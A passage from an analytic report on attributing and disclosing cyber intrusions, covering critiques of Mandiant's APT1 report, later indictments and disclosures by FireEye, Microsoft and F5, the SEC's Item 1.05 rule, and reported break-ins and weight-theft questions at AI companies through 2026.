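Within days, Jeffrey Carr, who ran the security company Taia Global, criticized this last step in *Mandiant APT1 Report Has Critical Analytic Flaws*. He accepted that China spied on a large scale, but objected that Mandiant had stopped looking for other explanations once it found one that fitted.

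Carr wanted Mandiant to use analysis of competing hypotheses, a method from Richards Heuer's textbook on intelligence work. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, then checks which ones each piece of evidence counts against. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help choose between them, however much of it there is. The analyst tries to disprove each explanation, keeps the one with the least evidence against it and reports how likely the others remain. By this test, the unit's need for English speakers is weak evidence, because any group that steals from American companies needs them too. Carr (2013), in *Who Are The Players in China's Targeting of Foreign Technology IP?*, later suggested other possible culprits, including foreign intelligence services and professional hackers who used Chinese servers to mislead investigators. He thought the hackers' carelessness was a reason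 to consider these alternatives.

Three Mandiant executives then spoke to Carr by phone. In *More on Mandiant's APT1 Report*, Carr (2013) conceded that they had tried out some alternative explanations before publishing, though less rigorously than he wanted. They also told him that they no longer used "APT" to mean only Chinese attackers. He then listed factual errors in the report. Mandiant had called Hebei, a province hundreds of miles away, a borough of Shanghai. It had placed a company linked to one of the hackers' email addresses "across the river" from the unit, but Carr measured the distance as 33 kilometres. He also claimed that the building where Mandiant had supposed 2,000 staff worked was the unit's kindergarten.

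Carr's readers disputed his criticisms, and one pointed out that Shanghai has a district called Zhabei, which would make the mistake about Hebei a confusion of names. Most of these errors don't affect the main argument. If Carr was right about the kindergarten, Mandiant had overestimated the size of the unit, but the unit was still in Pudong. The distances matter more, because Mandiant relied heavily on location. Pudong has millions of inhabitants, and Carr noted that Intel, NEC and many other technology companies had offices within eight miles of the unit, so an address in Pudong could be far from the unit's gates on Datong Road.

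The size of the operation was also disputed. Mandiant inferred from more than 1,000 servers that it had dozens or perhaps hundreds of operators, while the Internet Governance Project's *China, the US and Cybersecurity* (2013) estimated 20 to 30. The project, a group of internet policy scholars, accused Mandiant of hyping the threat but thought that some part of the Chinese government had ordered the operation or agreed to it.

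China's own rebuttal was weaker. According to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, Xinhua called the report "amateurish" and argued that hackers often route their attacks through foreign computers. That is a good objection to a victim whose evidence is a Chinese address in its logs, but Mandiant had looked one step further back, at the machines that controlled the relays. Carr made the argument better by noting that China has a great many open proxy servers, some of them in the networks Mandiant had identified. An outsider could have worked through those servers, but would have had to do so for years with almost no slips, and also answer text messages on a Shanghai phone.

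A foreign impostor is therefore very unlikely. The evidence available in 2013 did not rule out a contractor in Shanghai or another Chinese agency, and Mandiant should have allowed for both. Mandiant's conclusion was probably correct, but Carr was right that the company claimed too much certainty.

Two members of Congress with access to secret intelligence supported Mandiant's report. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House intelligence committee, called it "completely consistent" with what his committee had seen. Dianne Feinstein, his counterpart in the Senate, called it "essentially correct". Neither published any evidence. Rogers was already campaigning against Chinese espionage, and Mandiant had printed a quotation from him at the front of the report.

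### The group pauses and returns

Mandiant reported in the 2014 edition of M-Trends, its annual review, that APT1 and APT12 had both delayed returning to work after the Chinese New Year holiday in February 2013. They did not resume normal operations until about 22 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mandiant*. SiliconANGLE (2014) reported interruptions of 160 days for APT1 and 150 for APT12.

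*China Expands Cyber Spying* (The Diplomat, 2014) reported that APT1 replaced the servers and addresses Mandiant had published but kept the rest of its infrastructure. So the group had read the report and spent no more on new equipment than it needed to. Publishing the indicators forced the group to rebuild only once. Mandiant could still follow it through unpublished traces, which is a good reason to hold some back.

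It is less clear how other groups reacted. In 2013 Mandiant wrote that the report had "not directly affected" them, in a passage that CRN's *Mandiant* quoted. FireEye (2014), a larger security company that had since bought Mandiant, said in a presentation that all the groups had acted in coordination after the report and later returned to normal. If that's true, someone could probably give them all orders, which would be better evidence of state control than much of what Mandiant had printed. But the slides don't explain the change of view. FireEye also noted that Mandiant's report had stopped the intrusions for a while, but the Times's articles had not. It found no change in the groups' targets or methods after the pause.

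### Charges in 2014 and an agreement in 2015

Mandiant's report made it easier for American officials to speak openly, because its evidence was not secret. In May 2013 the Pentagon directly accused the Chinese government and military of hacking American companies. President Obama was preparing to raise the matter with Xi Jinping that June when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents on America's own hacking, which weakened Obama's position.

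On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking and economic espionage. These were the first such charges the United States had brought against agents of a foreign state. The department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* named six victims: Westinghouse, Alcoa, U.S. Steel, Allegheny Technologies, the American subsidiaries of the solar company SolarWorld, and the steelworkers' union.

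Prosecutors matched the thefts to the business interests of Chinese companies more closely than Mandiant had. They alleged that an officer stole pipe designs from Westinghouse in 2010, while it was building power plants in China and negotiating with a state-owned company. SolarWorld lost thousands of files in 2012, at about the time the US government found that Chinese competitors were selling solar products below fair value. The files included its lawyers' advice on the trade dispute. Another officer allegedly did programming work for a state-owned company, including building a secret database of intelligence on the steel industry.

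One of the accused was Wang Dong, whose name Mandiant had connected to the alias UglyGorilla. If the charges are true, Mandiant had identified the right unit. But the officers were in China, where American police could not arrest them, and no court has tested the evidence. The department itself noted that an indictment is only an accusation. John Carlin, who led its national security division, said the purpose was to expose "the faces and names behind the keyboards in Shanghai", as PBS reported. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* (2014) describes the charges as part of an attempt to establish an international rule against spying for commercial gain.

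In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people who stole trade secrets by hacking, and by September newspapers were reporting that his government was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two presidents agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. They did not promise to stop spying for military or political purposes, so neither the break-in at the Times nor the search for dissidents' email at Google would have violated the agreement.

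### Whether naming the attackers reduced theft

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) gives the best-known figures. It counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or in its interests, and 182 of these were at American organisations. The number in progress each month fell sharply, and Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the decline at 90 percent in two years.

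The order of events makes it difficult to credit any one cause:

- February 2013: Mandiant names APT1, which returns to normal operations by late July.
- May 2014: US prosecutors charge the five officers.
- Mid-2014: the number of break-ins that FireEye sees begins to fall.
- September 2015: Obama and Xi reach their agreement.
- December 2015: China moves its military hackers into a new Strategic Support Force.

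The agreement can't have started the decline, which began more than a year earlier. Mandiant's report probably didn't start it either, because the group it named was back at work nearly a year before the numbers fell. The charges came at the right time, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the decline, and China was also changing for its own reasons. Xi had been fighting corruption since he took power, including officials who used state resources for private ends, and in February 2014 he took personal charge of internet security policy. An army unit that did jobs for a steel company was an obvious target for such a campaign. The reorganisation of the army's hackers came too late to start the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

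The hackers may also have become harder to catch. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, mostly among its customers. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported that many people thought the groups had simply cut back on the noise that gave them away. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute, a research organisation, thought China had probably moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage to more precise theft. FireEye's own examples lend this some support, and in one of them exposure made the attackers harder to find. After someone published a report on one group's favourite tool in late 2014, the group built replacements, some with features to avoid detection.

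Some of the hacking moved elsewhere. Kurt Baumgartner of Kaspersky, a Russian security company, told Reuters that a group known as Mirage seemed to have stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to Russia and other former Soviet republics (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*, 2016). He had also seen new attacks on India, Japan and South Korea. If hackers were changing targets, American companies would be safer, but the total amount of hacking might not have fallen much.

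The thefts from Western companies had not stopped. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. A count of break-ins also doesn't measure the value of what the hackers took, and a few well-chosen thefts can do more damage than many careless ones.

FireEye attributed the decline to a combination of Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure, and did not try to separate their effects. It had an interest in concluding that the report by its subsidiary, Mandiant, had helped. Still, it is reasonable to think the report helped indirectly. It gave the US government public evidence and a political reason to act, and the government could threaten charges and sanctions, which a private company can't. On its own, naming the attackers seems to have reduced two groups' activity for about five months. A company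 that names its attacker to stop further theft can expect little effect unless its government follows up.

### What a private accuser should be able to show

Private investigators can do some things that governments find hard. They can publish evidence without exposing spies, and they are freer to speak when diplomats would prefer silence. They also collect evidence from many victims, as Mandiant did, and can look for the pattern that Bejtlich said was necessary.

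But an investigator can gain customers from a dramatic accusation, and loses less than a government does if the accusation is wrong. In Dark Reading's *One Year Later*, a writer who defended the report recalled that critics had accused Mandiant of spreading fear and using its clients' troubles for publicity. Thinkst (2013), a security research company, had little doubt that China hacked the United States, but worried that if other accusers adopted Mandiant's standard of evidence, several competing explanations of the same attack could all meet it, with no way to choose between them. Mistaken accusations can also hurt ordinary people. Mandiant published the name Mei Qiang while admitting that it could not tell which person with that name it meant.

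To make a sound accusation, a company or investigator should make separate claims about where the attack came from, who carried it out and on whose orders, giving the evidence and degree of confidence for each. The accuser should name the most plausible rival explanations and show which findings count against them, as Carr asked. The accuser should also publish enough technical detail for other investigators to check the work, and correct any errors.

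By 2016 FireEye had moved some way in this direction. It wrote that investigators never find a "smoking gun" and that attackers can plant false clues. It called the 72 groups "suspected" and doubted that the Chinese government directed or supported them all to the same degree. It listed soldiers, contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals among the people who might be behind them. Three years earlier, Mandiant had written that the attackers were either Unit 61398 or a secret organization doing similar work just outside its gates.

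## Companies that announced stolen code, 2020 to 2025: FireEye, Microsoft and F5

In December 2020 FireEye, the owner of Mandiant, announced a theft from its network. Microsoft disclosed several break-ins between the end of 2020 and early 2024, including the three in the table below. F5, an American maker of network equipment, disclosed one in October 2025. All three companies told the public more about their losses than Google had in 2010, but they differed in how long they waited and whether they named the attacker.

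| Company | Learned of the break-in | Announced it | Days | Attacker, as the company described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FireEye | late November 2020 | 8 December 2020 | under 20 | an unnamed state |
| Microsoft | by 17 December 2020 | 31 December 2020 | 14 or more | an unnamed state |
| Microsoft | 16 June 2023 | 11 July 2023 | 25 | a group based in China |
| Microsoft | 12 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 7 | a Russian state group |
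| F5 | 9 August 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 67 | an unnamed state |

### FireEye loses its attack tools

FireEye employed a red team, specialists who test customers' defences by attacking them as real intruders would, with the customers' permission. Over 15 years the team had built a large collection of scripts and programs for these attacks. In late November 2020 an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. FireEye's chief executive later told Congress that such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out (Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). FireEye checked anyway and found that the employee had not registered the phone. More than 100 of its staff then investigated almost around the clock.

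On 8 December FireEye announced the theft in a blog post and in a filing to the SEC, which Board Cybersecurity (2020) reproduces. The intruders had obtained red team tools and had mainly looked for information about certain government customers. FireEye had seen no evidence that they had copied data from the main systems holding customer information, and it promised to contact customers directly if that changed. It didn't say when it had noticed the break-in, as RFE/RL's *U.S. Cybersecurity Firm FireEye Hit By 'Nation-State' Attack, Russia Suspected* (2020) pointed out the next day.

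Mandia blamed "a nation with top-tier offensive capabilities" but did not say which. He cited the attackers' discipline, their narrow choice of targets and a combination of techniques that neither FireEye nor its partners had seen before. In February he added that investigators had compared the traces with FireEye's records of 17 years of break-ins. Most of this evidence is about the attackers' style, like the argument that only a military could have carried out Titan Rain, and outsiders could not check it. But FireEye claimed less than Mandiant had in its APT1 report. Reporters soon named Russia as the suspect, and in April 2021 the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

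### Why FireEye could publish countermeasures

Unlike Google, FireEye published technical help for other companies with its announcement. It released more than 300 countermeasures, most of them rules for recognising the stolen tools. A tool used against a network leaves traces, such as a particular string of bytes in a file on the victim's machine or a particular pattern in its traffic. FireEye still had copies of the tools, so it could work out these traces before anyone used the tools in an attack. It wrote the rules for free programs that many security teams already ran, including Snort, which inspects network traffic, and YARA, which searches files.

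FireEye (2020) said that the stolen tools contained no zero-days and relied on well-known methods. It could therefore list the flaws they exploited and tell other companies to install the existing patches. If the tools had exploited unknown flaws, FireEye would have had to wait for other software makers to fix them, or warn people about a danger they could do little about.

A thief could rewrite the tools until the rules no longer matched, and FireEye's own team had altered some public tools to get past basic detection. Rules like these also can't detect a thief who studies the stolen software on his own computer, because they help only when he uses it on a machine that someone is defending.

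FireEye began preparing before its announcement. The page for Mandiant's *FireEye Red Team Tool Countermeasures* (2020), the public collection of rules, dates from 3 December, five days earlier. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, directed people to the rules on the day of the announcement in its *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020). By February FireEye had published more than 500 countermeasures, and Mandia said the company had seen no evidence of any attacker using the tools.

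### The discovery of the SolarWinds campaign

After the announcement, FireEye still didn't know how the intruders had first got in. With no other leads left, its investigators examined a server running Orion, network-monitoring software from the Texas company SolarWinds. They took the software apart and found a back door hidden in SolarWinds' official updates. Any customer who had installed one of those updates had also installed the back door.

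FireEye told SolarWinds about its findings on 12 December and published them the next day, with indicators of compromise. It named SolarWinds because Orion users needed to know which product to check. It privately notified the organisations where it had found signs of the intruders, some dating back to the spring, but didn't name them publicly. Google had done the same for the other Aurora victims. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy also activated a "kill switch" in the malicious code that stopped it from running. This did not remove intruders who had already moved deeper into a network.

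According to Mandia, the campaign led to break-ins at dozens of organisations and left thousands more vulnerable. These organisations did not know until someone told them. FireEye's investigation uncovered the campaign, and probably would have even if the company had kept the theft it had suffered secret for another week. But a company hiding a break-in has a reason not to publish a discovery like this, because people will ask why it was investigating.

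FireEye's shares fell by as much as 9.8 percent on the first news of the hack (Sebenius, 2020, *Cybersecurity firm FireEye discloses that it was hacked, sending its shares spiraling*), but by the end of the month they were well above their price before the announcement. By then investors had learned that the same attackers had got into large parts of the US government, which made FireEye's failure look less unusual. Investors may also have expected more work for a company that investigates break-ins.

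### Microsoft: viewed code and a stolen key

Microsoft was another victim of the SolarWinds campaign. On 17 December 2020 it acknowledged that it had found the malicious updates in its network. Two weeks later it announced that the intruders had used an employee account to view source code. The account had no permission to change code, and Microsoft argued that the viewing added little risk because it designs its products assuming that attackers may know the source code. It blamed a sophisticated state but did not name one. In February 2021 it reported that the intruders had also downloaded parts of the code for Azure, its cloud service; Exchange, its mail software; and Intune, which manages companies' devices.

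Microsoft's argument has some merit, since the code of many secure programs is public. But people can examine public code and report its flaws, while only the company and the thieves can examine stolen code. By naming the products in February, Microsoft at least let customers judge which of their systems the theft might affect.

Another break-in at Microsoft shows what can go wrong when a company explains a theft before it understands it, although this one did not involve source code. In May 2023 hackers began reading email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. They had a Microsoft signing key, a secret value that its servers used to certify that a user had logged in. With the key they could forge that certification without anyone's password. The US State Department noticed the intrusion and reported it to Microsoft on 16 June. On 11 July Microsoft announced that the attackers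 were a group based in China, which it called Storm-0558.

The hackers got into the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 State Department emails (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft tried to explain how they had got the key in a post of 6 September 2023. It wrote that one of its systems had crashed in 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, which contained the key. It said an intruder had then probably taken the file from an engineer's account, but admitted that it had no logs of the theft.

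The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts set up by the US government to study major incidents, investigated the case. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), as quoted by TechTarget, found that Microsoft had no evidence that the key had ever been in a crash dump. Microsoft had told the Board in November that its September post was inaccurate. Schneier's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024) reprints the Board's complaint that Microsoft did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

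The wrong explanation therefore stood for 188 days, including about four months after Microsoft had admitted the error to the Board. During that time, customers could reasonably have believed that Microsoft knew how the key had got out and had closed that route. Microsoft had disclosed the break-in fairly quickly and named the attacker, but the Board faulted it for leaving the public with an explanation that the company no longer believed. Microsoft could have avoided this criticism by adding one sentence to the post in November.

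### The American reporting rule of 2023

The American rules changed while Microsoft was investigating the stolen key. In August 2023 the Federal Register published a rule that the SEC (2023) had proposed in March 2022. Unlike the staff's 2011 guidance, the rule was binding. Its part about individual incidents is Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which listed companies use to report important events between their regular reports. Large companies had to comply from 18 December 2023.

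A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, not of discovering the break-in, according to the law firm Weil's *SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Requirements Begin*. A company may need weeks to learn what the thieves took, and the rule requires only that it decide "without unreasonable delay". It can't delay the decision to postpone the filing, but outsiders will find it difficult to tell when an investigation has gone on too long.

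The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and any material effect it has had or is likely to have on the business. If the company doesn't yet know some of this, it must say so and file an amendment within four business days of finding out. It may leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response. The rule does not require it to name the attacker or other victims.

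The US Attorney General can permit a delay after concluding that disclosure would pose a "substantial risk to national security or public safety" and telling the SEC so in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days from the filing's due date, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a risk to national security can justify a further 60 days. After that, only the SEC can grant more time. Companies request a delay through the FBI, which wants them to make contact as soon as they decide that an incident is material.

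The risk has to come from the disclosure, so even a theft that does great harm to national security doesn't qualify for a delay if announcing it would make nothing worse. Under Justice Department guidelines from December 2023, a delay may be justified if the attackers used a technique that defenders can't yet counter, because an announcement could lead others to copy it.

### Microsoft names a Russian group

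Microsoft was one of the first large companies to file under Item 1.05. On 12 January 2024 it discovered that intruders had been reading the email of some of its senior leaders and some of its security and legal staff. They had guessed the password of an old test account in November 2023 and used that account to get into the mail system. Microsoft announced the break-in seven days after discovering it, in a blog post and a filing, and attributed it to Midnight Blizzard, the SVR group behind the SolarWinds campaign. The attackers had first searched for what Microsoft knew about them.

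Microsoft had followed this group for years, and the US government had already tied it to the SVR, so naming it required less new evidence than accusing an unknown group would have. Microsoft also risked little business, because it had stopped new sales in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But it had named China in the Storm-0558 case, even though it had offices and customers there. Microsoft's willingness to name attackers therefore probably depends more on how much it knows about them than on its sales.

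In January Microsoft wrote that it had no evidence that the group had accessed customers' systems, source code or AI systems. On 8 March it reported that the group had since used secrets found in the stolen emails to get into some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems. The January statement may have been true at the time, because the attackers seem to have reached at least some of the code later. This time Microsoft amended its filing and published the change itself, 49 days after the first announcement, but anyone who had read only the January post would still have believed the code was safe.

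### F5 waits 67 days

F5's best-known product, BIG-IP, sits between the internet and an organisation's servers and distributes incoming traffic among them. It often decrypts that traffic too, so an attacker who controls a BIG-IP device may be able to read passwords and move further into the network. F5 served more than 85 percent of the Fortune 500, according to *Cyber giant F5 Networks says government hackers had 'long-term' access*.

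On 9 August 2025 F5 learned that intruders had got into some of its systems, and it announced the break-in on 15 October in its *Form 8-K* (2025). By then its investigation had found that the intruders had been inside for a long time and had copied parts of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws F5 was still working to fix. Some of the stolen files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their devices. F5 promised to contact those customers after reviewing the files.

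F5 said it knew of no critical flaws among those it had not yet disclosed, and of no attacks that used any of them. It also said it had no evidence that the intruders had altered its code or the systems that turn the code into finished products. After SolarWinds, customers would have worried most about tampering, because a hidden change in an update could have reached all of them. F5 had two security companies, NCC Group and IOActive, check its finding that there was no evidence of tampering, according to its *Lessons we are learning from our security incident*.

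F5 blamed a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" and did not name the country. According to TechInformed, Bloomberg reported that US officials suspected a campaign based in China. *F5 Security Incident*, a client alert from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, soon repeated an attribution to a Chinese espionage group. F5 had little to gain from naming China itself, because its customers needed to install the same updates whoever had the code, and the press reported the suspected link to China anyway.

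The Justice Department decided on 12 September that a delay was warranted. F5 did not publish when it judged the incident material. If the department granted a single 30-day delay and F5 used all of it, the filing was originally due on 15 September, so F5 must have made its judgement on about 9 September, a month after the discovery. In that case, F5's investigation and the government's delay each account for roughly half of the 67 days.

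Neither F5 nor the department explained the delay. A spokesperson declined to give the reason, and F5 told customers only that it had tried to be timely, responsible and accurate. CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor* attributed the delay to law enforcement considerations, which F5's filing does not mention.

The unfixed flaws are a more likely reason for the delay. On the day of the announcement F5 released updates for 44 flaws in its products. If it had announced the theft in August, other hackers would have learned that someone had a list of unfixed flaws in BIG-IP. They could have looked for the flaws themselves or tried to get the list, while customers would have had no updates to install. But waiting also gave the thieves at least nine weeks to use the list against customers who did not know about the theft. Had they known, those customers could have watched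 their devices more closely or taken some off the internet. F5 knew of no attacks using the flaws, which suggests that the delay did little harm, but customers who did not know about the theft were also less likely to notice an attack.

The US government was ready when F5 announced the breach. That same day, CISA issued an emergency directive ordering federal agencies to find their F5 devices and install the updates, most of them within a week. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also published a warning, and a senior US official spoke of potentially "catastrophic" compromises, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of 'Catastrophic' Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). If F5 had not delayed its announcement, CISA would have had to warn agencies about flaws it could not yet help them fix.

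F5's shares fell 5 percent that day (*F5 stock falls after disclosure of nation-state cyberattack*, 2025) and roughly another 10 percent the next. At the end of the month, F5 forecast much slower sales growth for the coming year and expected the incident to disrupt some sales. Google's shares had barely fallen after its 2010 disclosure. Google earned most of its money from advertising, whereas F5 and FireEye sold security, so a break-in gave their customers a reason to doubt the product itself. Twelve days after F5's announcement, Cassidy (2025), the chairman of the Senate health committee, wrote to its chief executive as part of an inquiry into cyber attacks.

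### Banks ask the SEC to withdraw the rule

In May 2025, before F5 discovered its break-in, five American banking associations petitioned the SEC to abolish Item 1.05. They argued that public reports undermine confidential ones, because a company may have to announce an attack while the government is still quietly warning other targets. They also considered the delay procedure too narrow and too complicated to use during an attack. A ransomware gang had also exploited the rule in November 2023, when it complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to report the gang's attack. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) noted that two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had already raised similar concerns.

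The F5 case weakens the complaint about the delay procedure, since F5 obtained a delay and had its updates ready when it disclosed the break-in. But F5 is a large company with experienced lawyers and was already working with federal investigators. A smaller company might not manage to decide that an incident is material, contact the FBI and get an answer within four business days.

The associations do want companies to share information about attacks, as long as it stays confidential. They asked Congress to keep a law that protects such sharing (Pape, 2026, *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*). Mandia had made a similar case in 2021, two months after FireEye's announcement. He told Congress that fear of lawsuits and falling share prices kept companies from reporting break-ins, and proposed a confidential system modelled on the one American pilots use to report safety problems without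 punishment.

A confidential system would have helped the organisations that were unknowingly running SolarWinds' back door, if someone had passed the warning on to each of them. It would have worked less well for F5's customers, because there were too many of them for F5 to tell in secret. Investors would have learned nothing in either case.

In an April 2026 letter summarised by Free Writings, the associations again asked the SEC to withdraw Item 1.05 or, failing that, to narrow it and protect companies from liability for statements about what might happen. The rule was still in force that June, when Pape reported on the campaign against it, and there is no sign that the SEC has changed it since. But the SEC is reviewing its disclosure requirements line by line, and A&O Shearman, in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), expects the first final rules from its wider programme of reforms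 in early 2027.

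## What AI companies have disclosed about break-ins and copying, 2023 to 2026

Since 2022, intruders or employees have got hold of confidential information at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but none of these companies has announced a theft of model weights. They have been more open about customers who copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Anthropic has repeatedly named the Chinese companies it holds responsible.

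### The public record on weight theft

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote that as of December 2025 there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of weight theft. More than 100 experts advised on their review, so they would probably have heard of any case that was public. In early October 2026, Alexandra Alper of Reuters wrote that there were few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights. She named none, and "few" may just be a reporter's caution about a record that was in fact empty. If she had particular cases in mind, these are the likeliest:

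- In October 2022 someone broke into NovelAI, a small company that sells tools for writing stories and generating images. Its source code and image models soon circulated online.
- In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA on the forum 4chan, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers.
- In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

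NovelAI's case is closest to this report's subject because an outsider broke in. But the company had built its image models on Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could download, so the thief gained much less than the product of a full training run. The other two cases were leaks by people who had received the weights legitimately or got them from someone who had. None of the three involved a leading developer's most capable model, kept on its own servers. No newer case seems to have become public by early December 2026.

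This is weak evidence that nobody has stolen such weights. A theft becomes public only if the company notices it and someone then discloses it. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a company that limits how much data can leave its servers has a fair chance of noticing. But APT1 took terabytes from one victim's network. A state that stole weights would also have good reason to run the model where its developer could not see it.

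Victims often keep quiet too. Four of the 34 Aurora victims confirmed that they had been attacked. If AI companies confirmed thefts at the same rate, there would be about a 53 percent chance, (30/34)⁵, that none of five separate thefts would be confirmed. That rate is a rough assumption and probably too low, because reporters watch AI companies closely and some employees talk to them. Governments may also know of thefts that they keep secret.

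Chinese AI companies have gone to great trouble to train on the answers of American models, which is one hint that they don't have the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats theft, leakage and this kind of copying as separate routes to the same ability, and a company that had stolen the weights would have less need to copy the answers. But this is only weak evidence that no weights have been stolen, because an intelligence agency that stole them might not share them with companies.

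### Break-ins at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting that April but did not tell the public or, according to Fortune (2024), the FBI or other law enforcement. The New York Times revealed the break-in on 4 July 2024, about 15 months after the meeting.

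*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's full reprint of the Times article, gives the executives' reasons as two people familiar with the incident described them. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security.

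The first reason follows the logic of the breach-notification laws for personal data. The second is weaker because it depends on OpenAI's judgment about who the hacker was, which the company made without asking the FBI, who might have known more. A private individual can also sell what he has taken, or lose it to someone else.

Some OpenAI employees feared that China could steal the company's technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI systems, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments. He titled it "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information but that its real motive was political. OpenAI said his security concerns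 had not led to his departure.

The Reuters investigation also found that the hacker had taken details about GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI replied that the hacker had seen only Slack channels open to the whole company. That is only partly reassuring, because it means every employee could read those details.

The executives' view of the danger was common then. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that it would probably not do society great harm if someone else had Anthropic's latest technology. Anthropic could hardly have said the same about Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release two years later because of the model's hacking abilities.

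Google's known loss came from an employee. Linwei Ding, an engineer who worked on software for its supercomputing data centres, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to his personal accounts between May 2022 and May 2023, according to the indictment summarised in Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets*. He pasted the contents into Apple Notes and converted the notes to PDFs, which evaded the software Google used to detect such copying. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reported that Google confronted him only in December 2023, after it learned of some uploads. Google referred the case to the FBI, and the public learned of it when agents arrested him in March 2024. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

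Ding's files described the systems used to train models, not the weights, which would be much harder to disguise as notes. Still, he copied files for a year before anyone stopped him, even though his company had excellent security staff.

In 2026, outsiders broke into OpenAI and Anthropic and disclosed the break-ins themselves. In July, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to get into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They also reached some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI thanked them, and told Reuters that the repository does not contain model weights and that much of its most sensitive work is stored elsewhere. In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had entered Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models.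 Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records, which leaves open how much Cathedral learned about the models.

OpenAI's best-known case began on 30 September 2026, when it found a thumb-sized recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI used its own models to trace the device to an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, then fired him and called the FBI. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reported that he had planted it about two days earlier and spent about a month asking an AI assistant about meeting rooms and calendars. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and the Justice Department announced the charge on 13 October.

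The criminal complaint did not name the company, but OpenAI identified itself that day, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had "no indications" at that time that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI had told the FBI about the case at once, and the public learned of it 13 days after OpenAI did.

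OpenAI may have changed its policy since 2023, but the arrest would have made the case public anyway, and reporters would soon have worked out which company it was. The case also reflected well on OpenAI, which had caught the suspect itself, whereas in 2023 it had no arrest or success to report.

OpenAI did not accuse any government. Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke of an attempt "by a Saudi national", without saying whom the man worked for. Prosecutors later alleged that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit Alfozan for a new AI venture, but no court has tested the evidence, and Alfozan is charged only with trying to intercept conversations.

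| Company and date | What the intruder or employee reached | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | staff discussions, including details of GPT-4 | two unnamed people, through the press |
| Google, 2022 to 2023 | more than 500 files on AI infrastructure | prosecutors |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | employees' accounts and the main code repository | the researchers who broke in |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | an executive conference room | prosecutors, then OpenAI the same day |
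| Anthropic, October 2026 | internal Slack channels, by the intruder's account | the company that broke in |

The company was not clearly the first to disclose what happened in any of these five cases. The list excludes undisclosed break-ins, so it can't show how often AI companies stay silent. But it is little evidence that they would voluntarily disclose a theft of model weights.

### Anthropic names Chinese users of its models

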